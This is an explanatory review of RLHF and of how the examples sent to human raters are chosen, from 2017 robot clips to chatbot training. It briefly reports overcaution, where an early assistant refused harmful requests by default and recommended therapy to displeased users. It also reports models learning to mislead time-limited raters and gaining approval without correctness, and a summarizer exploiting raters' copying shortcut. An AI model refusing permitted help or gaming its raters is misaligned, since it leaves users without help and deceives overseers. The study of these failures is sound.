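# Human feedback as a stand-in for judging generated text, and the problem of choosing which examples to send for it

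## Human feedback and the choice of examples: the basic ideas

In machine learning, human feedback means people's judgements of a model's outputs, which developers use to train or test the model. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on it heavily. A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes another, the response. Most commonly, a person called the rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, a choice called a comparison. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of using many comparisons to improve a model. Its current form dates from 2017, when researchers had people compare short clips of simulated robots and video games, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

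Raters cost money, and there are always more prompts and responses than they could read. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats a contract of about $500,000 for comparisons as small, and guesses that developers have spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model. So someone has to choose which examples the raters will see. In active learning, a branch of machine learning older than RLHF, the learning algorithm selects them.

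### Judging text that has no answer key

A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is easy to mark, because once people have labelled the photographs, a computer can check a million predictions against those labels without asking anyone again. A request such as "Write a metaphor about time" has no such labels to check against. Requests like this are not unusual. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected short English messages that real users had sent to a chatbot and had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort them. This gave 26,070 messages that allow many good answers and 8,817 that do not.

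Researchers have tried to judge generated text by writing a reference answer and counting how many words the model's output shares with it. But "The meeting is off" and "They cancelled it" can mean the same thing, and they share no words. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) reports that these word-overlap scores often match human opinion poorly, and even worse once developers train a model to raise them.

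Quality also has several dimensions. In the survey's example, a model summarizes a text about the promise of artificial intelligence and the ethical concerns it raises as "AI can change industries." A rater might give the summary full marks for fluency but 0.7 for relevance, because it omits the ethical concerns. A comparison reduces these judgments to one bit, and each rater decides privately how to weigh them, so two raters can agree on every fact about two responses and still choose differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

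When a computer can check the answer, as with many mathematics and programming problems, developers now often reward the model for passing the check instead of using a human rater. Lambert describes this as a separate stage of training. By 2026 RLHF is one stage among several, used mostly for outputs that no program can check.

For that remainder, the rater's choice is a proxy, because the developer wants a true and useful answer and the dataset records only which answer one person picked after a short reading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish the reward the developer really wants, the reward a time-limited rater records, and the simple automatic stand-in used in training. In their programming experiment, they wanted programs that passed every test for a problem, 34 tests on average. Raters had ten minutes per program and,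 in a pilot, wrote about 2.4 simple tests each, so the training signal checked only the two easiest tests. The raters' verdicts correlated with this signal at 0.59, almost as well as with another rater's verdicts (0.63), but their correlation with actual correctness was 0.49. The verdicts thus matched the two-test signal more closely than they matched correctness, and a model trained on such verdicts can gain approval without getting better at the task.

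Ratings can also differ from a response's actual usefulness because raters judge it before acting on it. *RLHS* (2025) compared ordinary RLHF with a variant in which the feedback comes after a simulation of the response's consequences. Ordinary RLHF scored higher on immediate satisfaction, but the variant scored higher on true utility and hindsight ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues say comparisons should still be a fair proxy when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views on it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response meet these conditions. Questions about political neutrality or emotional support are much less likely to meet them.

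### From comparisons to a trained model

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs a rule that connects hidden quality to visible choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

The probability that a rater picks response A over response B is 0.50 if their scores are equal, 0.73 if A scores 1 point higher, and 0.95 if A scores 3 points higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons within one prompt therefore cannot show whether its responses are better than those to another prompt.

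The model is convenient but rather crude. It treats two responses as equally good when raters split 50–50, whether the raters were indifferent or half of them strongly preferred one response and half the other.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual RLHF procedure built on this formula:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on good example responses, so that it can follow instructions at all.
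2. The model writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts, and raters choose between them. Developers then train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry.
3. The language model, now called the policy, writes fresh responses. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to score higher.

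In the second step, the penalty for each comparison is −log P(the choice the rater made). If the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B.

The third step needs a brake. The reward model is reliable only on text like the text the raters saw, and a policy free to chase the score will wander off to where it is wrong. The objective is therefore to maximize

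average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where x is a prompt from a set D, y is a response that the policy π writes to it, and π_ref is the model from the first step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy has a simple form: it multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two responses and one scores a point higher. With β = 1 the best policy writes the better response 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1 it does so about 22,000 times as often.

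Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which inverts that last relation to express the scores in terms of the best policy: r equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in score between responses to the same prompt. A developer can therefore substitute β log(π/π_ref) for the score and train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

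Comparisons also differ in how much they change the policy under the DPO update, which weights each one by the probability that the policy's implied scores currently give to the order the rater rejected. The weight is 0.05 if those scores favor the rater's choice by 3 points, 0.5 if they are tied, and 0.95 if they favor the other response by 3 points. The heavily weighted comparisons aren't necessarily the best ones to collect, because a rater's mistake can produce the same high weight as a policy's mistake.

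Both methods take the set D as given. The objective is an average over D, and the formula doesn't specify how the prompts were chosen or which pairs of responses went to the raters. If 90 of every 100 prompts are about programming, a policy can do very well on average while handling the other ten badly. If the comparisons include no medical questions, the reward model will still score medical answers, but it will have no medical comparisons to base those scores on. Rafailov and colleagues note that learning from human preferences typically starts from a fixed batch of comparisons collected beforehand. Three years later, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) criticizes standard methods for treating the dataset as "a fixed, static artifact".

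### Letting the learner choose

Active learning replaces the fixed batch with a loop. The learner trains on the labels it has, scores each unlabelled candidate in a pool by how useful its label would be, sends the top few to a rater, adds the answers to its data and trains again. The scoring formula is called the selection rule. It has to beat the baseline of random sampling, which needs no scoring and gives a representative sample of the pool.

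A pool of photographs exists before the loop starts, but a developer working with text must first create the pool. Each candidate for labelling is a query, meaning a prompt with two responses, and the responses have to be generated. Melikidze and colleagues have 30 language models answer each prompt. Their reward model predicts a score for each response and estimates how uncertain that score is. A selection rule then picks two of the 30 responses, a judge compares them, and the reward model trains on the result before the next batch. The judge in their experiments is itself a large language model, which keeps the study affordable and repeatable. They use every prompt in the pool, so their learner chooses only which two responses to compare.

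A developer could choose more than that.

The choice of prompt matters because some prompts give raters no basis for a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues mention generic greetings, where raters must still answer even though their answers reveal nothing about what they value.

Choosing examples includes choosing which two responses to a prompt the rater will compare. Thirty responses to one prompt make 435 possible pairs. If the two responses are nearly equal in quality, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the rater's choice will be close to a coin flip. If the gap is wide, the rater's choice is reliable, but the reward model may already predict it.

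Expert raters cost more. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgement on a reading-comprehension answer and up to $9 for one on a computer program, for which they recruited computer science and electronic engineering students. Raters also differ in what they want from a response, as the several meanings of "helpful" suggest.

Each extra judgement on the same example uses money that could have bought a judgement on a new one. Jiang and colleagues gathered 31,250 judgements, 25 for each example, which works out at 1,250 examples. The same money would have bought one judgement on each of 31,250 examples. Their choice suited a study of disagreement, and they found plenty of it. A developer training a reward model might well prefer more examples with fewer judgements on each.

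### Two queries that look the same

A selection rule needs a measure of the learner's uncertainty. A common approach is to use an ensemble of several reward models, trained slightly differently, each of which predicts how likely the rater is to pick response A. The following example uses five models and two queries.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The five predictions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 |
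| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.128 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the five predictions | 1 bit | 0.58 bits |
| Expected information from one label | 0 bits | 0.42 bits |

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin has 1 bit, a certain outcome has 0, and an event with a 90% chance has 0.47. A label on the second query would be very useful to this ensemble, while a label on the first would be useless. A rule that picks queries with average predictions near 0.5 would still rank the two equally, because their averages are the same.

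Suppose the learner starts with equal trust in the five members, 0.2 each, and the rater picks A on query 2. By Bayes' rule, the trust in each member that predicted 0.9 rises to 0.36, and the trust in each that predicted 0.1 drops to 0.04. The combined prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.76. If the rater had picked B, it would have fallen to 0.24. On query 1, no member did better than any other, so the trust doesn't change whichever the rater picks.

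The last row of the table comes from a formula by Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They wanted the label that would most reduce the learner's uncertainty about which model is right. Computing the expected reduction directly takes a lot of computation, because it requires retraining for every possible answer to every candidate. They showed that it equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which can be calculated from the numbers in the table alone. The rule selects queries on which the members make confident predictions but disagree with each other. It applies as readily to comparisons as to ordinary labels, since predicting a preference means classifying a pair. They also noted reports that cruder rules repeatedly selected the noisiest examples.

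The two queries illustrate the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, so more labels can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself, here from raters who disagree with each other or with themselves, and it remains however many labels are collected. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give even odds on both, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. All of the 1 bit of uncertainty on query 1 is aleatoric, while the 1 bit on query 2 splits into 0.58 aleatoric and 0.42 epistemic.

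Variance can be split in the same way. The total variance is 0.25 on each query, and on query 2 it divides into 0.122 aleatoric and 0.128 epistemic. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses the variance split because the entropy split lacks several properties desirable in a measure of ignorance.

Both calculations depend on the quality of the ensemble. Five models trained on the same data can agree because they all make the same mistake, and five predictions of 0.5 may mean that none of them was trained on similar prompts. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) reports that as image classifiers grew, the epistemic share of the total fell, reaching about 20% in the largest. Adding members to the ensemble raised the share again. The paper also proves that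 the two quantities can constrain each other when the members are nearly certain, which for five members means an average entropy of at most 0.2 bits, well below the 0.58 of query 2. The largest network had 41 million parameters, far fewer than a modern reward model, so we can only guess how far the decline carries over to reward models. If it does carry over, a selection rule would have only a weak signal to use.

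*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for several different things, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that what counts as "reducible" depends on what the learner is allowed to observe. If the learner gets a new piece of information about each example, some of the uncertainty that looked like chance may disappear. For comparisons, the obvious missing information is who the rater is. Suppose half the raters always prefer the shorter response. If the model isn't told who is choosing, its predictions on query 1 will never beat a coin flip. With that information, it can predict nearly every choice once it has learned each rater's habit from the labels on query 1, which had looked worthless.

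## 2017: Comparing clips of robots and games, with queries chosen by disagreement

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes the experiments that gave RLHF its current form. The researchers trained several reward models and sent raters the pairs of clips on which those models disagreed most, rather than random pairs. Roboticists had already been choosing which questions to ask people for some years.

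### Two earlier ways to choose a question

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had swarms of robots in mind. An expert can't easily write down a reward for one member of a swarm, or demonstrate what it should do, but can often say which of two runs looks better. In their method the robot shows one new run at a time, and the expert says whether it beats the best run so far. The program describes each run by the share of time the robot spent in various states, and it assumes that the expert's score is a weighted sum of those shares. Many sets of weights will fit the answers given so far. The value of showing a new run u is

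value(u) = average over those weights of max(score of u, score of the best run so far).

Suppose two equally plausible sets of weights remain, and the best run so far scores 5 under both. Run A scores 8 under one set and 2 under the other, so its value is (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5, with the 5 coming from the current best run. Run B scores 4 or −2. Its score is as uncertain as A's, but its value is only 5 because it scores below the current best under both sets. Under this rule, a question adds value only if its answer could give the robot a better run.

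Computing this average exactly took too much computation, so Akrour and colleagues approximated it. They tested the method on simulations of driving a car up a mountain and choosing doses of a cancer drug. After about 15 rankings, it matched a rival method that had started from an expert's demonstration. However, a program provided the rankings in place of an expert. In a separate artificial test, random selection came to perform as well as the rule as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

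Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, relied more directly on uncertainty. Their reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to each prediction. The error bar is wider for outcomes less like those the expert has already rated. The program picked a promising outcome and requested a rating only if the error bar was large compared with the noise in the expert's ratings. Raising the threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 times the noise roughly halved the number of requests in a simulated reaching task but moderately reduced performance. They used numerical ratings because a comparison conveys only one bit of information.

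They also trained a real robot hand to pick up a box, with 150 grasps in each of three trials. The first two trials took 6 and 12 ratings. In the third, a thumb joint broke and the hand had to find another grip. The new grips were unlike anything the expert had rated, so the program's uncertainty rose and it began requesting ratings again, for a total of 27.

### Three reward models and a pool of candidate pairs

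Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this approach to much harder tasks, controlling simulated robots with many joints and playing Atari video games from images alone. They used neural networks for the policy and the reward models, and trained them side by side while the raters worked. To choose queries, the program took clips of one to two seconds from recordings of the policy's behavior and formed ten times as many pairs as the raters would see. Three reward models each predicted the probability that a rater would prefer the first clip, and the program sent the raters the pairs for which these predictions varied most between models.

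The rater can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. A clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it. Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, however wide the gap in score. To make the three models differ, they trained each on its own random resample of the comparisons.

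Most raters were contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took three to five seconds per query on average. Each robot task used 700 human comparisons and each Atari game used 5,500, which came to between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on Atari were more mixed. In Q*bert, the policy never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward formula, using 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

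The labels were also cheap. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Halving the number of queries would have saved $18 per game, so there was little reason to put much effort into a better way of choosing them.

### The test against random queries

Christiano and colleagues tested the rule by repeating the training with randomly chosen queries. They plotted the results as learning curves, averaged over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games, but gave no table or count of wins. They assessed the rule in one sentence, calling it "a crude approximation" and adding that in some tasks "it actually impairs performance".

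Gleave and Irving (2022) give a more favorable summary in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They write that the method improved efficiency in around three quarters of the tasks, though they also call its performance highly variable. The 2017 experiments covered eight robot tasks and seven games, so three quarters would be about eleven of fifteen. The text of the 2017 paper neither confirms nor contradicts that figure, and counting wins from the curves requires deciding how big a gap between two noisy averages counts as a win. Even eleven wins would be weaker evidence than it may seem, because if the rule made no difference and each task were a coin flip, it would still win eleven or more about 6% of the time.

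The test also favored the selection rule, because the labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. This removed nearly all of the rater disagreement that can mislead such a rule, but the rule still lost on some tasks.

In the same experiment, the timing of the comparisons seems to have mattered more reliably than choosing the most disputed pairs. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, instead of throughout, the policy sometimes learned bizarre behavior. In Pong it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips.

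In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) stopped choosing queries by disagreement. Three of them had worked on the 2017 paper, and six of their nine games came from it. They report that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed the training of the reward model, so they chose clips at random. They give no numbers, so this result is hard to weigh, but they had good reason to keep a rule that worked. They did save labor by starting the policy from expert demonstrations, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

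### Uncertain, but irrelevant to the policy

Christiano and colleagues wrote that one would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information, citing Akrour's work. Disagreement between reward models doesn't measure that value. For example, when a robot has learned to stand and is now learning to walk, its reward models may still disagree about whether lying face down is better than lying on its back. A rater could settle this in three seconds, but the answer wouldn't help the robot walk better, because it no longer falls over.

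Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, had already turned this point into a selection rule, which they called expected policy divergence. The program first updates the policy using the current reward model. It then imagines a rating for some outcome, updates the reward model with that rating, and updates the policy again from the same starting point. The usefulness of the question is

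average over possible ratings of KL(policy with the rating, policy without it).

Suppose a rating could raise or lower a movement's predicted reward by one point, and the policy update multiplies the movement's probability by exp(change in reward) and then rescales all the probabilities. If the policy makes this movement half the time, the rating would change that share to 73% or 27%, and the expected divergence from the current policy is 0.11. If the policy makes it once in 1,000 attempts, the expected divergence is about 0.0006. The reward model is equally uncertain in both cases, but by this measure the rating would be expected to change the policy well over a hundred times as much in the first.

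On a simulated pendulum, this rule needed fewer than half as many ratings as a standard one and performed slightly better. On a simulated arm, it reached the same reward with fewer ratings and stopped querying once the policy had settled, while the standard rule kept refining the reward model needlessly. However, the rule requires a trial update of the reward model and the policy for each candidate question, which is feasible for an arm with 100 parameters but hardly practical for large neural networks and thousands of candidate pairs.

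A much less demanding remedy is to ask only about the policy's recent behavior. By the early 2020s, many programs trained the policy on a store of everything it had done and drew their queries from the same store. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) had a simulated agent cross a square to reach a goal, and compared where its current policy took it with the clips selected for queries. Both random selection and selection by disagreement typically picked clips from places the policy no longer visited.

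They fixed this by picking clips at random from a small buffer of the newest recordings, usually the last ten, and using a single reward model. On six simulated walking, running and standing tasks, this clearly beat two established methods that chose queries by the disagreement among three reward models. The full method also changed how the policy reused its past experience and cut extra training examples out of each labelled clip, so the choice of queries can't explain all of the improvement. Querying recent clips still helped in tests that added one change at a time. Taking 20% or 50% of the queries from all the stored recordings made the results worse.

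The strength of random sampling as a baseline therefore depends on the pool it draws from. If the pool is relevant, random sampling can do better than careful selection from an outdated pool.

But stale clips don't explain the disappointing results of 2017. The reinforcement learning algorithms in that paper learned from the policy's current behavior, and the queries came from the same recordings. Hu and colleagues say that methods of this type don't have the problem. Ibarz's team also drew its clips from each new round of training. The cause may instead be that three reward models are too few to estimate uncertainty well, or that the most disputed pairs were so similar that one answer made the next redundant.

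At a 2025 conference, Feng, Jiang and colleagues, in *DUO*, presented a method that deals with relevance, uncertainty and redundancy in turn. It keeps the whole store of past behavior but scores each recording by

sum over its steps of log π(action taken | situation),

which is higher when the current policy π would be likely to act the same way. Recordings with below-average scores drop out, and the program samples the others in proportion to how far they exceed the average. An old recording can therefore still qualify if the policy would repeat it today, which a rule based on age alone would miss.

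The program then cuts these recordings into clips, pairs them and discards every pair on which all the reward models favor the same clip. For example, it would discard a pair with predictions of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.95, despite their wide spread, because all three models expect the same winner, but it would keep a pair with predictions of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest prediction. Finally, it groups them by the pattern of predicted reward differences over the course of the clips and sends the rater one pair from each group.

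Feng and colleagues compared this method with five others on seven simulated control tasks. It did best on most of them and fell a little behind Hu's method on one. On a door-opening task it tied with the others, but it needed only about 2,760 queries while they used almost their whole budget. Removing any of its three parts lowered performance. Some of the advantage came from timing, since the method spreads its queries over a longer stretch of training. When the researchers gave the other methods a similar schedule on a four-legged walking task, all of them improved, but none matched it.

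A program again supplied most of the labels. In the only human test, a single user who already knew the task answered 150 queries for each of two methods to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot trained with the new method succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with an older, widely used method could hardly stand. This is a large difference, but the test covered only one user and one task. The researchers also tried artificial raters with various human failings. With the rater that sometimes gave wrong answers, the new method did slightly worse than Hu's, which doesn't estimate uncertainty.

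## 2019 to 2022: Language models trained on human comparisons, with no rule for choosing them

Between 2019 and 2022, three projects at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, another AI company, made RLHF the standard way to train chatbots. The researchers kept the reward model of 2017 but left out the selection rule, so they did not rank candidate queries by how useful a label would be. They still had to decide where the prompts and responses would come from, and these decisions strongly affected the resulting models.

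### A summarizer that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two were to continue an excerpt from a book, in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize news articles or posts from the discussion site Reddit. The prompts were random draws from existing collections of books, articles and posts. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and a rater picked the best. Offering four responses instead of two made better use of the time the rater spent reading the prompt. The reward model extended Bradley-Terry to four options, so that the probability of picking response i is

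exp(ri) / (sum of exp(r) over the four responses).

With equal scores, each response has a 25% chance. A response that scores a point above the other three has a 48% chance.

The style tasks needed few labels. Raters preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 human choices to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Models trained on 20,000 choices were hardly better.

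For summarization, the researchers trained the model on 60,000 human choices. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in the datasets for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Raters slightly preferred an even simpler method, which copied the first three sentences of every text.

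The trained model was a little selective about which openings it copied. Its summary started with the post's first three words for 28% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so the model may not have learned this from the raters.

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, compared with 6 in each dataset for the original model. They didn't think accuracy could explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. They suggested that raters did so because they could work quickly by mainly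 checking whether the sentences appeared in the article. Gleave and Irving later described the raters as working under time pressure and using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The speed explanation is plausible, but Ziegler's team didn't test it, for example by giving some raters more time.

The way the team collected labels made the problem harder to catch. Raters worked for the labelling company Scale AI and judged new responses while the model was training, so their answers had to come back quickly. By the time Scale identified a careless rater, some of that rater's choices could already be in the reward model. Once, while the researchers were asleep, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded for text that raters marked down. The instructions told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write only that. The researchers suggested that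 any rater should be able to halt training, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can halt production.

### Training and checking the raters

Many of the same researchers tried again a year later. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, treated the copying model as a failure of communication, because the raters and researchers had different ideas of a good summary. They stopped collecting labels during training and instead sent raters large batches, retraining the models between batches. They also changed how they worked with raters:

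- New raters practised on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they learned at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
- Before seeing the original post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This brought out ambiguities that a rater who had already read the post might miss.
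- Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could measure agreement and discuss differences.
- Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours and sometimes in video calls. They earned an hourly wage however many comparisons they completed.

The prompts were again Reddit posts. The team removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates and kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow. About two thirds of the remaining posts with usable summaries were about relationships.

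Raters now compared two summaries at a time, and the team collected 64,832 comparisons. The summaries came from a changing mix of models and from the people who had written the posts. According to the paper, about 44% of the comparisons included a human-written summary, and fewer than a quarter included one from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan for the mix and "chose what seemed best at the time".

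The results were much better. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The best model, with 6.7 billion parameters, was still preferred about 65% of the time after a correction for its longer summaries. We can't attribute all of the improvement to the raters, because the team also used larger models, changed the training algorithm and started from a model already trained on human-written summaries.

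Stiennon's team also examined 20 cases in which their own raters strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. In 13 of them the summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The summaries in this dataset were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. Some of the 2019 raters' preference for copied sentences may therefore have been a reasonable response to poor human-written summaries.

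### Prompts from customers and from the raters themselves

A general assistant needs prompts on far more subjects than a summarizer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of its prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. People rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3 model, so raters wrote the first prompts. They made some up freely and based others on uses that customers had described when applying for access.

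The team deleted prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and accepted at most 200 from each user. The cap could have affected only a few heavy users, since the average customer in the reward model's training data contributed about five prompts. These rules made the data more varied, but prompts that the model already handled perfectly could still pass.

The reward model's training data had 33,207 prompts, about four fifths of them from customers. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yields 6 to 36 comparisons. The total is therefore between about 200,000 and 1.2 million, but the paper doesn't give an exact figure. Pairs from the same prompt are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after one pass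 through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 also received examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Prompts that reflect ordinary use leave out some kinds of questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories and did not question the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it makes such errors because few training prompts contained a false premise. They suggest having people deliberately look for prompts on which the model fails.

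In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters held conversations with a model on any subject they liked. At each turn the model gave two responses, and the rater chose one and continued from there. Depending on the version of the task, raters either asked for help and chose the better response or tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the worse one. The project collected about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

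Continuing conversations from the worse response worked well for finding bad behavior, but it produced few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. The model could score well on such requests by refusing. Earlier versions even recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Their final assistant did about as well as professional writers, with raters preferring its responses 56% of the time, though the researchers considered many of the writers' prompts too easy.

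Anthropic chose its raters by their writing. Its researchers looked at the most prolific raters, about 20 people who had produced roughly 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They assumed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and didn't select raters by how often they agreed with anyone else.

### How often raters agreed

The agreement rates in these papers are hard to compare directly, because two people who choose at random agree half the time when there are two options but only a quarter of the time when there are four. The last column of this table corrects for that by dividing each rate's distance above chance by the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

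| Project | Who chose | Agreement | By chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two raters | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Rater and researcher | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters | 72% | 50% | 44% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Rater and researcher | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two raters | 73% | 50% | 45% |
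| Bai and colleagues | Rater and researcher | 63% | 50% | 26% |

The two figures from 2019 come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 46% for agreement between raters and researchers, so the second row may be too low. Either way, agreement rose considerably after Stiennon's team began training raters, and it was low again at Anthropic, which didn't screen for it. Anthropic's assistant still turned out well, so noisy labels are evidently enough to train a good model if there are many of them and the errors aren't all in the same direction. The errors in 2019 may well have been, if many raters were using the same shortcut.

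An average of 72% also doesn't show whether disagreement is spread evenly across comparisons or concentrated in some of them, which matters for choosing examples. Each rater could have an 83% chance of making the majority's choice on every comparison, or raters could always agree on 44% of the comparisons and choose at random on the other 56%. In the second case, a developer who could recognize that 56% in advance would save more than half the label budget. Stiennon's figures suggest something in between, with agreement of about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons and 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest.

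One label per comparison can't distinguish these cases, and Stiennon and Ouyang's teams usually collected only one. Stiennon's team found that taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they preferred to label more comparisons. They also tried discarding the labels that raters felt less confident about, and found that the reward model did better when those labels were kept. Bai's team dropped every comparison in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference, and doesn't report testing that choice.

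### Fresh responses instead of selected ones

The closest thing to active learning in these projects was to collect new comparisons as the model improved. Ziegler's team did this continuously. If N0 is the number of labels collected before training and N the final number, the number required by the time a fraction t of training was complete was

N0 + (N − N0) × (1 − (1 − t)²).

Halfway through training, raters had therefore supplied three quarters of the remaining labels. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times along the way.

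To test whether this helped, they also trained a model on 60,000 choices among responses from the original GPT-2, collected in advance. The paper's introduction says that raters preferred the model trained on fresh responses 71% of the time on Reddit posts, but its detailed results give 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news. The two methods tied on the style tasks. The researchers warn that training runs vary a lot and that they could not afford to repeat runs with human raters, which leaves some doubt about even the direction of the summarization result.

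Bai and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger model. They trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from their starting model, and another on the same number of comparisons, a third of them from the starting model and the rest from improved versions. Raters clearly preferred the second assistant. The raters may have improved over the project, which would make the later labels better for reasons unrelated to the responses, but the two tests together are reasonable evidence that fresh data helps.

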